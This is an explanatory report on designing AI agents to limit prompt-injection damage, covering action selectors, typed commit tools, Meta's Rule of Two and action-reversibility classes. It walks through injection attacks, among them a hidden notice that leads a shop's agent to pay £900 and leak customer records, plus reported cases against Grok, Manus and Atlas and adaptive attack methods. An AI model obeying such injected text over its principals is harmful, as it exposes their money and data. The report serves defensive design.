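# Action selectors and typed commit tools: limiting what prompt injection can make an AI agent do

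## How injected text comes to trigger an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model proposes actions, such as looking up an order or sending an email, and the software carries them out. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, in incoming emails, web pages and shared files. These strangers can put instructions in the text, and the model will sometimes follow those instead of doing its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and nobody has found a way to prevent it completely.

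Some defences are designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what actions a fooled model can trigger. An action selector is a model that only maps requests to predefined actions and never sees what those actions return. It is one of six design patterns that researchers proposed in 2025 for agents exposed to prompt injection. What this report calls a typed commit tool (the field has no settled name for it) performs a single kind of irreversible or outbound action and accepts only arguments of restricted types. For example, it might accept an order number instead of letting the model choose any bank account. Ordinary code checks each call before it takes effect. How much these measures can prevent depends on how injected text, such as a sentence in an email, leads to an action, such as a bank transfer.

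### The agent loop

Take an invented online shop. Its agent reads customers' emails and the shop's order records, and it can refund, reply and cancel. The shop has given it one standing instruction: deal with each new email according to the returns policy. When an email arrives, the loop runs like this:

1. The software assembles the model's input from the shop's instruction, a description of the available tools, and the email.
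2. The model reads all of it and produces text. Part of that text may be a tool call, which is a structured request consisting of a tool's name and its arguments, for example `look_up_order(order="58213")`.
3. The software picks the tool call out of the model's output and executes it.
4. The software appends the result, here the order record, to the model's input.
5. The model reads the longer input and proposes the next call, and so on until it answers without calling a tool or the software reaches a limit.

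Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, describe the same cycle for agents they built at Google DeepMind. The model only writes requests, and the software acts on them, using the shop's credentials to access the order database or the bank.

By the fifth step, the input holds the shop's instruction, the customer's email and a database record as one continuous text. A database can receive a command and its values through separate slots, so that a value never runs as a command, but a language model has no such slots. Developers can label the parts of the input and train the model to take the labels into account, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat an email only as data. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that language models lack "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data".

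In a direct injection, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent fetches or receives while working for someone else. The shop's case is indirect because the agent works for the shop and the customer is an outsider. If the customer typed the same text to the agent in a chat window, the injection would be direct, but the shop would lose the same money. Both differ from a jailbreak, in which a user tries to get a model to break its maker's rules, usually to obtain harmful content. For the shop, anything an attacker could have written or altered counts as untrusted data, however it reaches the agent.

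### An attack on the shop

Suppose the shop's developer built two general tools to handle refunds and replies. `send_payment(account, amount)` pays any sum from the shop's balance to any bank account. `send_email(to, subject, body)` sends any text to any address. Cancelling has its own tool.

An attacker buys a £20 kettle and writes to the shop to complain that it arrived broken. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a paragraph in white type on a white background that imitates a notice from the shop's accounts department. According to the notice, the refund for this order is £900 and goes to a new account, and this week's order records must go to an outside address for an audit.

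The model looks up the order, which is real. If it then treats the notice as an instruction, it proposes `send_payment` with the attacker's account and £900. The call has the right form, so the software executes it and adds "payment sent" to the model's input. The model then proposes `send_email`, with other customers' names and addresses in the body. The attacker has not had to steal a password or break into any system. Neither tool is linked to order 58213, so no code compares the £900 with the price of the kettle. With these tools, the shop is protected only if the model judges every email correctly.

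Deployed products have failed in much this way. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's assistant Grok in which the attacker's instructions arrive as ciphertext and the model decrypts them in its own sandbox. Adversa, a security company, reports that the attack leaked users' full chat histories without the victim clicking anything. Such a leak is an outward action that can't be undone. Adversa found the attack itself and sells protection for agents, so independent confirmation would be useful.

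A second case had a milder outcome. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* relays the account of researchers at Salt Labs, who sent hidden instructions to a Gmail inbox connected to the agent Manus. Manus spotted their early attempts. The researchers then encoded a harmless piece of JavaScript in an obscure notation, and Manus decoded it and ran it on a server before warning the inbox's owner. The vulnerability has since been fixed. Attackers send such emails too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails that target human readers and AI assistants at once.

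### How researchers measure it

Most numbers in this field come from AgentDojo or from tests that resemble it. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo with four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill that sits in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of pairs above 900.

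In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an email body. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the environment's state to see whether the money moved. The check doesn't use a language model because an injection that fools the agent might fool that model too.

The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure utility both with and without an attack. Under attack, a task counts only if the agent completes it without any side effects from the attack.

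Attack success rate and utility need to be read together, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a less extreme example. Progent, a defence that sits outside the model, cut the mean attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. It also cut utility from 47.5% to 20.8% in the Slack environment and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the workspace environment, a loss that a shop might well find unacceptable.

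### The case for defending the model

Developers can defend against injection by training models to ignore instructions in tool results and by adding detectors, which are classifiers that scan text for injections. The shop could then keep both its general tools without redesigning anything, and if the defence works well, the agent loses none of its usefulness.

Recent models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from the July 2026 system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5. Attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that the rate for the previous model, Opus 4.8,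 was 5.5% on the same test, and that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it lists.

Safeguards around the model help too. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.8 system card, reports that attacks on that model's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

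Rates like these may be good enough for an agent that can do little damage, but an attacker can email the shop repeatedly. If each malicious email had an independent chance *p* of working, *n* emails would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.5%, two hundred emails give about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording often resists similar ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would compound to about 38% over fifteen independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The risk therefore grows with each attempt, though more slowly than the formula predicts, and an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats the same attempt.

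### Why it yields no guarantee

Most published defences have been tested against static attacks, which use a fixed list of injection texts written in advance. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and revises the text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Each attack repeated a loop of proposing candidate texts, trying them on the defended system, scoring the outcomes, and using the scores to produce better candidates. They ran this loop with gradient-based optimisation, a language model trained through reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggested the mutations, and more than 500 human participants in an online competition.

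The adaptive search succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences change the prompt, one by setting the untrusted text apart with special markers and the other by repeating the user's request after it. Static AgentDojo attacks had succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

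Nasr and colleagues deliberately made the test severe. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power who, when facing a detector, could also see its confidence score. The shop's attacker would not see that score. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and they collectively succeeded every time on a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. All twelve defences in the sample depend on how some model behaves when it reads the attacker's text, so we can learn little from the results about limits that ordinary code places on the action itself.

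In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues tested models newer than those of 2025 on 100 synthetic scenarios. The attacker was a swarm of sixteen agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and the three open-weight models in 1% each. The attacker's strength also mattered. When three weaker Gemini models led the attack, none broke Argon within 150 tries.

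The models might resist injection better in service than they did in this test, for two reasons. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, and they chose harmless target actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task, so the models could not rely on recognising a dangerous action. They might more readily resist an injected request to transfer £900 to an unknown account. In a smaller trial with the outside safeguards on, a different attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash.

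Other tests in 2026 point the same way, with some encouragement for checks outside the model:

- In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard stopped every static attack on one older model and let through 28.0% of adaptive ones, while some defences at the level of the whole system held up. Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague, and "deal with each new email" is about as vague as requests get.
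- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) pitted an adaptive attacker against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in application code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker there was after embedded secrets, though, and code can search for a known secret more easily than it can tell whether a payment is proper.
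- Progent's attack success rate was 2.6% under an adaptive attack, no higher than under the standard one. That was a single hand-written attack template, so it is weak evidence.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training defence, does not count the failure of its adaptive attack as robustness, because the attack mostly got no signal to learn from. The developer Simon Willison (2026) grants that training has made injection much harder, but after 6,000 failed attempts on one system he still would not recommend deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. Schneier welcomes the progress in specific cases but considers prevention impossible in general.

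### The Rule of Two

If the model may fail, the designer has to decide what it can reach when it does. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
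- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The theft succeeds only if the assistant can take in the spam, read the inbox and send the message, so blocking any one of these stops it. Meta says the rule does not cover everything, since an agent can still make mistakes without an attacker and a user can approve a bad action without reading it.

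The shop's agent has all three properties. It needs A because its purpose is to handle customers' emails, and it needs B to look up what a customer has bought. That leaves C, which covers actions that can do harm because they change something or send information out. C can be restricted without being removed. For example, one of Meta's remedies for the email assistant lets it send new messages only to trusted recipients. The shop must still pay refunds and answer customers, so it too can only restrict C. A payment tool that accepts any account and any amount puts almost no restriction on it.

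## The action-selector pattern

An action selector restricts what an agent can change or send. It picks from a list of predefined actions and never receives their results. Luca Beurer-Kellner, Beat Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed the pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* and called it an "LLM-modulated switch statement". In programming, a switch statement uses a value to choose which of several prepared branches to run. Here, the language model supplies that value.

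All six of the paper's patterns follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. At a minimum, the agent must have no tool that could damage the system or expose its secrets. Its replies must also be safe for whoever reads them next, because they can leak private data through a link or steer another agent.

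In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2025) assumes that an attacker who gets any text in front of the model controls everything it produces next, including its tool calls. This is pessimistic, since recent models resist most injections, but it is the right assumption for working out the worst case. An action selector avoids the problem by never taking in untrusted input. Willison explains that such an agent can't read an email or fetch a web page, but it can send the user to a page or show them a message.

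### One request, step by step

The shop's agent reads customers' emails, so it can't be an action selector. Suppose an employee reads the emails instead and types requests to the model. The employee has order 58213 open. The developer has written five actions that work on whichever order is open: refund it, cancel it, send the customer a returns label, show the delivery history, or pass the order to a manager. The employee types "kettle came broken, give them their money back".

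1. The software assembles the model's input from the list of five actions and the employee's sentence. It leaves out the customer's email and the order record.
2. The model outputs `refund_order`.
3. Ordinary code compares this output with the five names on the list. If the model had written anything else, such as `send_payment`, the code would have refused it.
4. The code refunds the open order in the way the developer laid down, and shows "£20 refunded" on the employee's screen.
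5. The software discards the exchange. The next request starts from the list of actions and a new sentence.

The hidden notice about a £900 refund is still in the customer's email, but the model never reads it. The employee might read and believe it, but no action on the list pays £900 to a new account.

These five actions take no arguments. In a more flexible variant, each action is a template with placeholders, and the model fills them in. The employee can then ask about an order that isn't open. A template for looking up a delivery might be this fixed database query:

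`SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`

When the employee asks whether 58213 has shipped, the model supplies only the number. The developer has fixed the rest of the query, so the model can't turn a lookup into a deletion or read a different table. The database receives the number in a separate slot for values, and the answer goes to the screen.

Placeholders increase the number of different calls the model can make. Five actions without arguments allow five possible calls per request. If each action takes an order number and the shop has 10,000 orders, there are 50,000. In general, the number of possible calls for each template is the product of the numbers of values its placeholders accept, and the total is the sum over all templates. A developer can still reason about the 50,000 calls, because they are five kinds of action applied to different orders. But a free-text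 placeholder of 200 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ones on a standard keyboard, has 95^200 possible values, which is too many for anyone to review in advance.

### The argument for immunity

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, use a notation for agents that makes the argument short. They divide the model's input at step *t* into a trusted part *T* (the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the task), an untrusted part *U* (web pages, documents, tool outputs) and the interaction history *I*<sub>*t*</sub>. An undefended agent chooses its action as

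*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = π(*T*, *U*, *I*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where π stands for the model. For an action selector that starts afresh with each request, this shrinks to

*A* = π(*T*), with *A* one of *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Since *U* does not appear, changing *U* cannot change *A*. This holds however well the model resists injection, so a model that obeyed every instruction it read would be as safe from outsiders in this position as the most robust model on the market. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore call the design "trivially immune".

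The argument has three premises:

- The model reads only trusted text.
- The set of actions is fixed, and code enforces it.
- Nothing that an action returns reaches the model.

The rules about what the model reads and what returns to it keep outsiders from influencing its choice. The fixed set of actions limits the damage from a wrong choice, whatever caused it. If the model misunderstands the employee, it still picks one of the five actions that the developer reviewed. People can break these premises in several ordinary ways when they build or use a real system.

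#### A user pastes hostile text

A trusted user can enter an attacker's text by hand. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) describes a case in Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. The Atlas address bar accepts both web addresses and commands to the agent. Jordà, who works for the security company NeuralTrust, wrote strings that begin like a web address, contain a deliberate error, and continue with instructions in plain English. The browser could not read such a string as an address, so it passed the whole string to the agent as if the user had typed a command.

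In the demonstration, the agent opened NeuralTrust's website. An attacker could put such a string behind a "copy link" button and wait for someone to paste it. Jordà suggests that the same trick could make the agent delete files from a user's Google Drive, but the post doesn't demonstrate this. SC Media's report on the finding adds that Atlas treats plain text in the address bar as a prompt by default, whereas other browsers commonly run a web search. Jordà recommends treating text from the address bar as untrusted and asking the user to confirm before the agent uses a tool.

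Atlas is not an action selector, but the shop's employee could make the same mistake by pasting a paragraph of the customer's email into the request box. The claim of immunity would then fail, because the pasted text could lead the model to choose the wrong action. The harm would still be limited. The model could wrongly refund an order, but it couldn't pay £900 to a stranger.

#### The chat history carries results forward

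Most chat software sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, including the results of earlier actions. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, points out that an attacker's text in that stored conversation can reach the model when it chooses later actions.

An action selector built on such software is therefore safe only for its first turn. Suppose the developer adds an action that displays the customer's email. The employee asks to see the email, and the software displays it but also saves it in the conversation. When the employee next types "fine, do that", the model receives the email, including the hidden notice, along with the request.

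The developer can prevent this by storing only the employee's requests and the names of the chosen actions, not the results. This is less convenient for the employee, who has to spell out each request because the model can no longer use the email to interpret a request like "do that".

Software defaults can cause the same leak within a single turn. Agno, a framework for building agents, has a setting that ends the run after a call to a chosen tool and shows the result to the user, which is roughly what an action selector needs. In the example in Agno's *Stop After Tool Call*, the setting applies only to `web_search`, but the toolkit also gives the model `search_news` by default. If the model called `search_news`, the run would continue and the articles could reach the model. The documentation's remedy is to name the one permitted tool explicitly.

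#### A second model reads the output

Results that never return to the selector may still go to another model. The shop might add a second model that summarizes a long complaint in two lines for the employee. An instruction hidden in the complaint can't affect the selector, but it can change the summary, perhaps to "customer has returned the kettle, refund due". The employee, believing this, then requests a refund. If the second model has its own tools, an attacker can also use the injection to try to trigger them directly.

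The selector remains immune in both cases, but the shop is still vulnerable. To protect the whole system, the developer has to trace where every result goes and apply the paper's principle to each model that processes it.

#### A placeholder accepts free text

Suppose the developer adds the action `send_reply(order, message)` and lets the model write the message. The action's name is on the fixed list, but the list no longer describes what the action can do. If an employee has pasted hostile text into the request, the model may copy an attacker's link or a stranger's address into the message.

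A short length limit may not prevent harm. In one case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting method names of up to 30 characters pass from untrusted documentation to a coding agent. Willison questions whether that is safe, giving the 29-character example `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which alludes to a command that deletes files. He raises this as a worry, not as a tested attack, but it shows that a length limit still leaves room for an instruction, whereas a placeholder that accepts only the number of an existing order does not.

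### Two of the paper's case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare possible designs for each of ten applications. They discuss the trade-offs on paper and report no attack success rates. Two of the applications use an action selector.

The operating-system assistant carries out tasks on a user's computer, such as finding and moving files. With a full command line, the model can in principle do every task, but any file it reads may contain instructions that lead it to run harmful code. Even without an attack, it may delete many files by mistake. Restricting the model to a few standard commands offers only limited protection. The command `find`, for example, searches for files but can also execute code on the files it matches, so allowing it may allow nearly any action. The paper recommends replacing it with a purpose-built search tool. Asking the user to confirm each command is tiresome,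 and most users can't judge what a command does.

With an action selector, the developer writes a fixed set of commands and the model translates requests into them. The paper describes this as immune to injection because the model never reads any files. But the developer has to do most of the work in designing the commands, and users lose most of the benefit of having a language model search for things. For example, finding "the invoice from that plumber last spring" requires reading invoices, which the model can't do under this pattern.

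The paper's preferred design for this application is a controller that uses a separate, isolated model to process each file and accepts only a constrained answer, such as yes or no. A malicious file can then affect only how the assistant treats that file, although the assistant may still move it to the wrong place.

In the customer-service example, a furniture retailer's chatbot answers questions about products and opening hours, and it can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. Its reference material is internal to the company, so the main risk in the paper's analysis comes from what customers type. A customer might coax the bot into an embarrassing statement, or an attacker might trick a customer into pasting a prompt that leaks the customer's own data. The obvious defence, a classifier that decides whether a message is about furniture, makes one decision for the whole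 message, so an attacker can put an unrelated request in the same message as a question about sofas.

In the stricter design, the developers write a list of requests that an honest customer might make, and the software checks whether each incoming message resembles one of them. It can do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software measures the cosine similarity between the embedding *q* of the message and the embedding *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of each stored request:

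cos(*q*, *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) = (*q* · *s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*s*<sub>*i*</sub>‖)

A value near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction. If the best match is close enough, the software runs the request and sends the result to the customer.

However, the bot also refuses harmless requests that the developers did not think of. A lower threshold reduces these refusals but produces more wrong matches. The paper concedes that an attacker can craft a message whose embedding is close to that of a stored request, but argues that all the stored requests are presumably safe to execute. This argument works only if the software executes the stored request. If it used similarity only to decide whether to pass the customer's own words to a model, a message that combined a stored request with an attack might get through, much as it would with the topic classifier.

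Whether an action is safe to execute also depends on who requests it. For example, a customer might try to return someone else's order. The paper proposes requiring customers to log in or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session, neither of which relies on the model.

### The other five patterns

In the paper's remaining patterns, some model does process untrusted text, and the design limits where the effects can spread.

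- Plan-then-execute: the model writes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the software holds it to that list. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to John Doe, a hostile calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email but can't change who receives it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such agents, recommends combining the pattern with other protections.
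- Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each untrusted item and returns a constrained answer, for example whether a file is an invoice. A later step combines the answers without seeing the items.
- Dual LLM: a privileged model has the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model handles the quarantined model's output only as named variables whose contents it can't see. Willison proposed this design in 2023.
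- Code-then-execute: the privileged model writes a small program that specifies which tools to call and how data passes between them. Software can then track untrusted values as the program runs. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example.
- Context minimisation: the software removes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose. When a customer asks for a car quote and adds a demand for a discount, the software turns the message into a database query and deletes the message before a model presents the result.

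The paper recommends combining patterns, since no single one is likely to suffice for every use. For example, if the furniture retailer wants a model to phrase the results of its chatbot's actions, the retailer can add context minimisation, which removes the customer's message from the model's input before that step.

### When the agent must read before it acts

Action selection protects the shop by having an employee read customers' emails, which is the job the shop wanted to automate. To automate it, the shop has to let the model read the emails again, and then the immunity argument no longer applies. The agent is useful only if it acts on untrusted text, such as an email asking for a cancellation, so *A* must depend on *U* in the notation above.

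Telling the model to ignore all instructions in what it reads would not help either, because the agent sometimes has to follow one to finish its task. *RAISED* gives the example of a service that asks the agent to enter a confirmation code sent to the user's inbox.

Planning ahead is of limited use here. Hu and colleagues point out that a plan made before the agent reads anything can't account for what the agent learns later. They are writing about software engineering, where an agent inspects code, runs it, sees it fail and revises its idea of the fault. The shop's task is much shorter but has the same problem, because the choice between a refund and a cancellation depends on the email.

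Hu and colleagues' own design lets a little information through. One agent reads the untrusted text but can't take privileged actions. It passes short hints to a second agent, which can take those actions but never sees the text. The software truncates or blocks any hint over a length limit and runs an injection detector on the rest. Hu and colleagues report that the design kept utility high and prevented injection attacks on coding tasks and on AgentDojo.

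Its security depends on the assumption that successful attacks on the strongest models need long texts. Hu and colleagues have observed this in current models, but a better attacker could succeed with a shorter text. A hint limited to a few fixed values, such as "faulty", "late" or "wrong item", could not contain an instruction, but an attacker could still control which value the second agent receives.

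The fixed set of actions doesn't depend on what the model reads, so the shop can keep it even if the agent reads emails again. Suppose the agent can only refund, cancel or send a standard reply, each for the order that the email is about. On Willison's assumption, the attacker now picks the action. An attacker who bought the kettle can get £20 back even though it works, but a customer could probably have got the same refund by lying in plain English. If the actions accept any order number, though, a single email could make the agent cancel other customers' orders, which it would have no reason to do if it were just handling a complaint about a kettle.

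A short list of actions can also allow harm even when every action on it is legitimate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's current task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an injected instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack usually counted as a success only if it left no trace in the agent's final answer, so the user would have no reason to look further.

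Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and both models have since had successors. The choice of targets matters more here than the rates, because any sensible list of actions for an email assistant would include marking a message as read, just as the shop's list has to include cancelling an order.

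## Which actions cannot be taken back

If a hidden instruction makes the shop's agent cancel the wrong order, an employee can usually reopen it, but if the agent emails the order records to a stranger, nobody can get them back. A developer who knows which tools can do lasting damage can put the strictest checks on those and let the agent use the rest more freely.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them:

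- A reversible action *a* has an exact inverse *a*<sup>−1</sup>. Performing *a* and then *a*<sup>−1</sup> leaves the world as it was, as when an agent sets a flag and then clears it.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. An agent can cancel a booked ticket and pay the fee, for example.
- An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Deleting data without a backup is an example.

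A separate class covers actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The scheme resembles one from 1980s database research, in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating step that can run if a later step fails. When a developer decides which actions need a check before they take effect, compensable actions belong with the irreversible ones, because the operator can't fully restore the previous state.

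Zhai and colleagues want users to be able to change their minds while an agent is working, and they chose their examples for that purpose. They call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, and they treat fetching a web page as having no effect. Neither label is safe when the agent is under attack. If the agent has emailed customers' addresses to a stranger, a correction doesn't remove them from the stranger's inbox, and a request for a web page can include data that the agent should have kept private.

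### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The agent's principal, meaning the person or account it acts for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

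Suppose the shop's agent could also change delivery addresses, and it replaces a customer's address with a wrong one. The order system keeps the old address, so the shop can still reverse the change. Once a courier has collected the parcel, someone outside the shop has acted on the wrong address, and restoring the old one in the database no longer undoes the effect.

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five classes:

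| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no external state | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access rights and credentials | Ask each time |
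| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible; includes every disclosure | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Small leftovers can separate R1 from R2. In one database test, an agent created a table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, but the database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before.

The accompanying software gives each call the class of its worst effect and treats any unknown tool as R4. Rules about a call's arguments can lower the class, for instance when a file tool only previews an edit. Such rules need care because a database query that begins with `SELECT` looks like a read but may call a function that changes data.

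A developer can also lower a tool to R1 by having other software save the old state before each call. If the save fails, the original class applies again. Saving the old state can't lower the class of a disclosure, because the recipient still has the information.

### Irreversible, severe and outbound

Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity, because whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much harm it does. A standard reply that says "we have received your email" is R4, since the shop can't unsend it, but it hurts nobody. If the agent cancels a thousand orders the week before Christmas, the action is compensable because the shop can reopen them all, but many presents will arrive late. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't offer their classes as a replacement for limits on what an agent may do.

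An outbound action sends something outside the system, such as a message, a payment or a web request. Every disclosure to an outsider is both outbound and irreversible, but some other actions have only one of these properties. Deleting the only copy of the order records is irreversible, although nothing leaves the shop. Booking a courier is outbound but reversible, because the shop can cancel for a fee. If a developer put checks only on outbound tools, the agent could still delete the records.

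### Cases where undoing fails

A public post is the simplest example of an action that deletion cannot fully undo. If the agent publishes a customer's complaint on the shop's page and removes it a minute later, some visitors may already have read or copied it. Waghmare and Sufi class the post as R4 even though the software has a delete button.

Calendar invitations are harder to classify. When an agent adds an event, the calendar software may email the guests, and deleting the event doesn't unsend those emails. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications and classify such a change by whether the agent can restore the calendar itself. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts notifications may choose a higher class. The higher class is safer against prompt injection, because an attacker who can choose the guests and the event's description can use the invitation as an email.

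The documented way to undo an action may also work only in some circumstances. Programmers use Git to record successive versions of their files, each called a commit, and to merge separate lines of work. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled a commit as R1 because a command called a soft reset undoes it. In their tests, the reset worked after an ordinary commit. When the agent committed during an unfinished merge, the reset restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to track the merge, so the R1 label needs a condition.

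Undoing an action can destroy someone else's work too. In another test, the agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to remove the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file:

- Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time.
- Restoring it only if nobody had touched the file since kept the colleague's work but left the agent's edit in place.
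- A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's.

When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The edits in these tests were made one after the other, so the results don't cover two people writing at the same time.

#### A web fetch that carries data out

An agent that fetches a page can also send data. The model can put anything in the address, as in `https://audit.example/log?customer=...`, and whoever runs that server receives it.

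Waghmare and Sufi class an ordinary fetch as R0, but their software also tracks what has happened in the session. Once the agent has read any data, the software raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. They tested this session guard on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from AgentDojo and from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. They compared it with a simpler rule that asks for approval before every write.

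Attackers reached their goal in 47 of the recorded runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action in 29 of these. The session guard would have paused that action in all 29 runs, while the simpler rule would have paused it in 18. The 11 additional cases all come from AgentDojo's Slack environment and depend on treating web fetches as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web fetches as ordinary reads, the guard also caught only 18. The comparison is therefore evidence about web fetches more than about the five classes.

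The guard triggered 1,904 approval requests in the 1,209 runs without an attack, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The difference is small, but both totals are high. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the guard. Nobody approved or refused anything in this replay, and a refusal could have changed the rest of a run, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the guard would prevent in use.

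### Ways to assign the class

#### Hints from the tool's provider

Many developers connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Under this standard, a server offers tools and the agent's software, called the client, calls them. A March blog post from the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains four hints that a server can attach to a tool:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing. The default is false.
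- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something and not just add to it. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside entities. The default is true.

By default, a tool without hints is treated as dangerous. The risk comes from false hints, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

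Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. According to the blog post, hints from a trusted server can help decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but guarantees need network controls or a sandbox. Even an accurate hint describes only one tool, and a tool that searches emails is much more dangerous in a session that also has a tool for sending them.

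The hints also can't mark a tool as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, other open-world tools became R4, and the remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints produces R2, the class for compensable tools.

#### Labels written by hand

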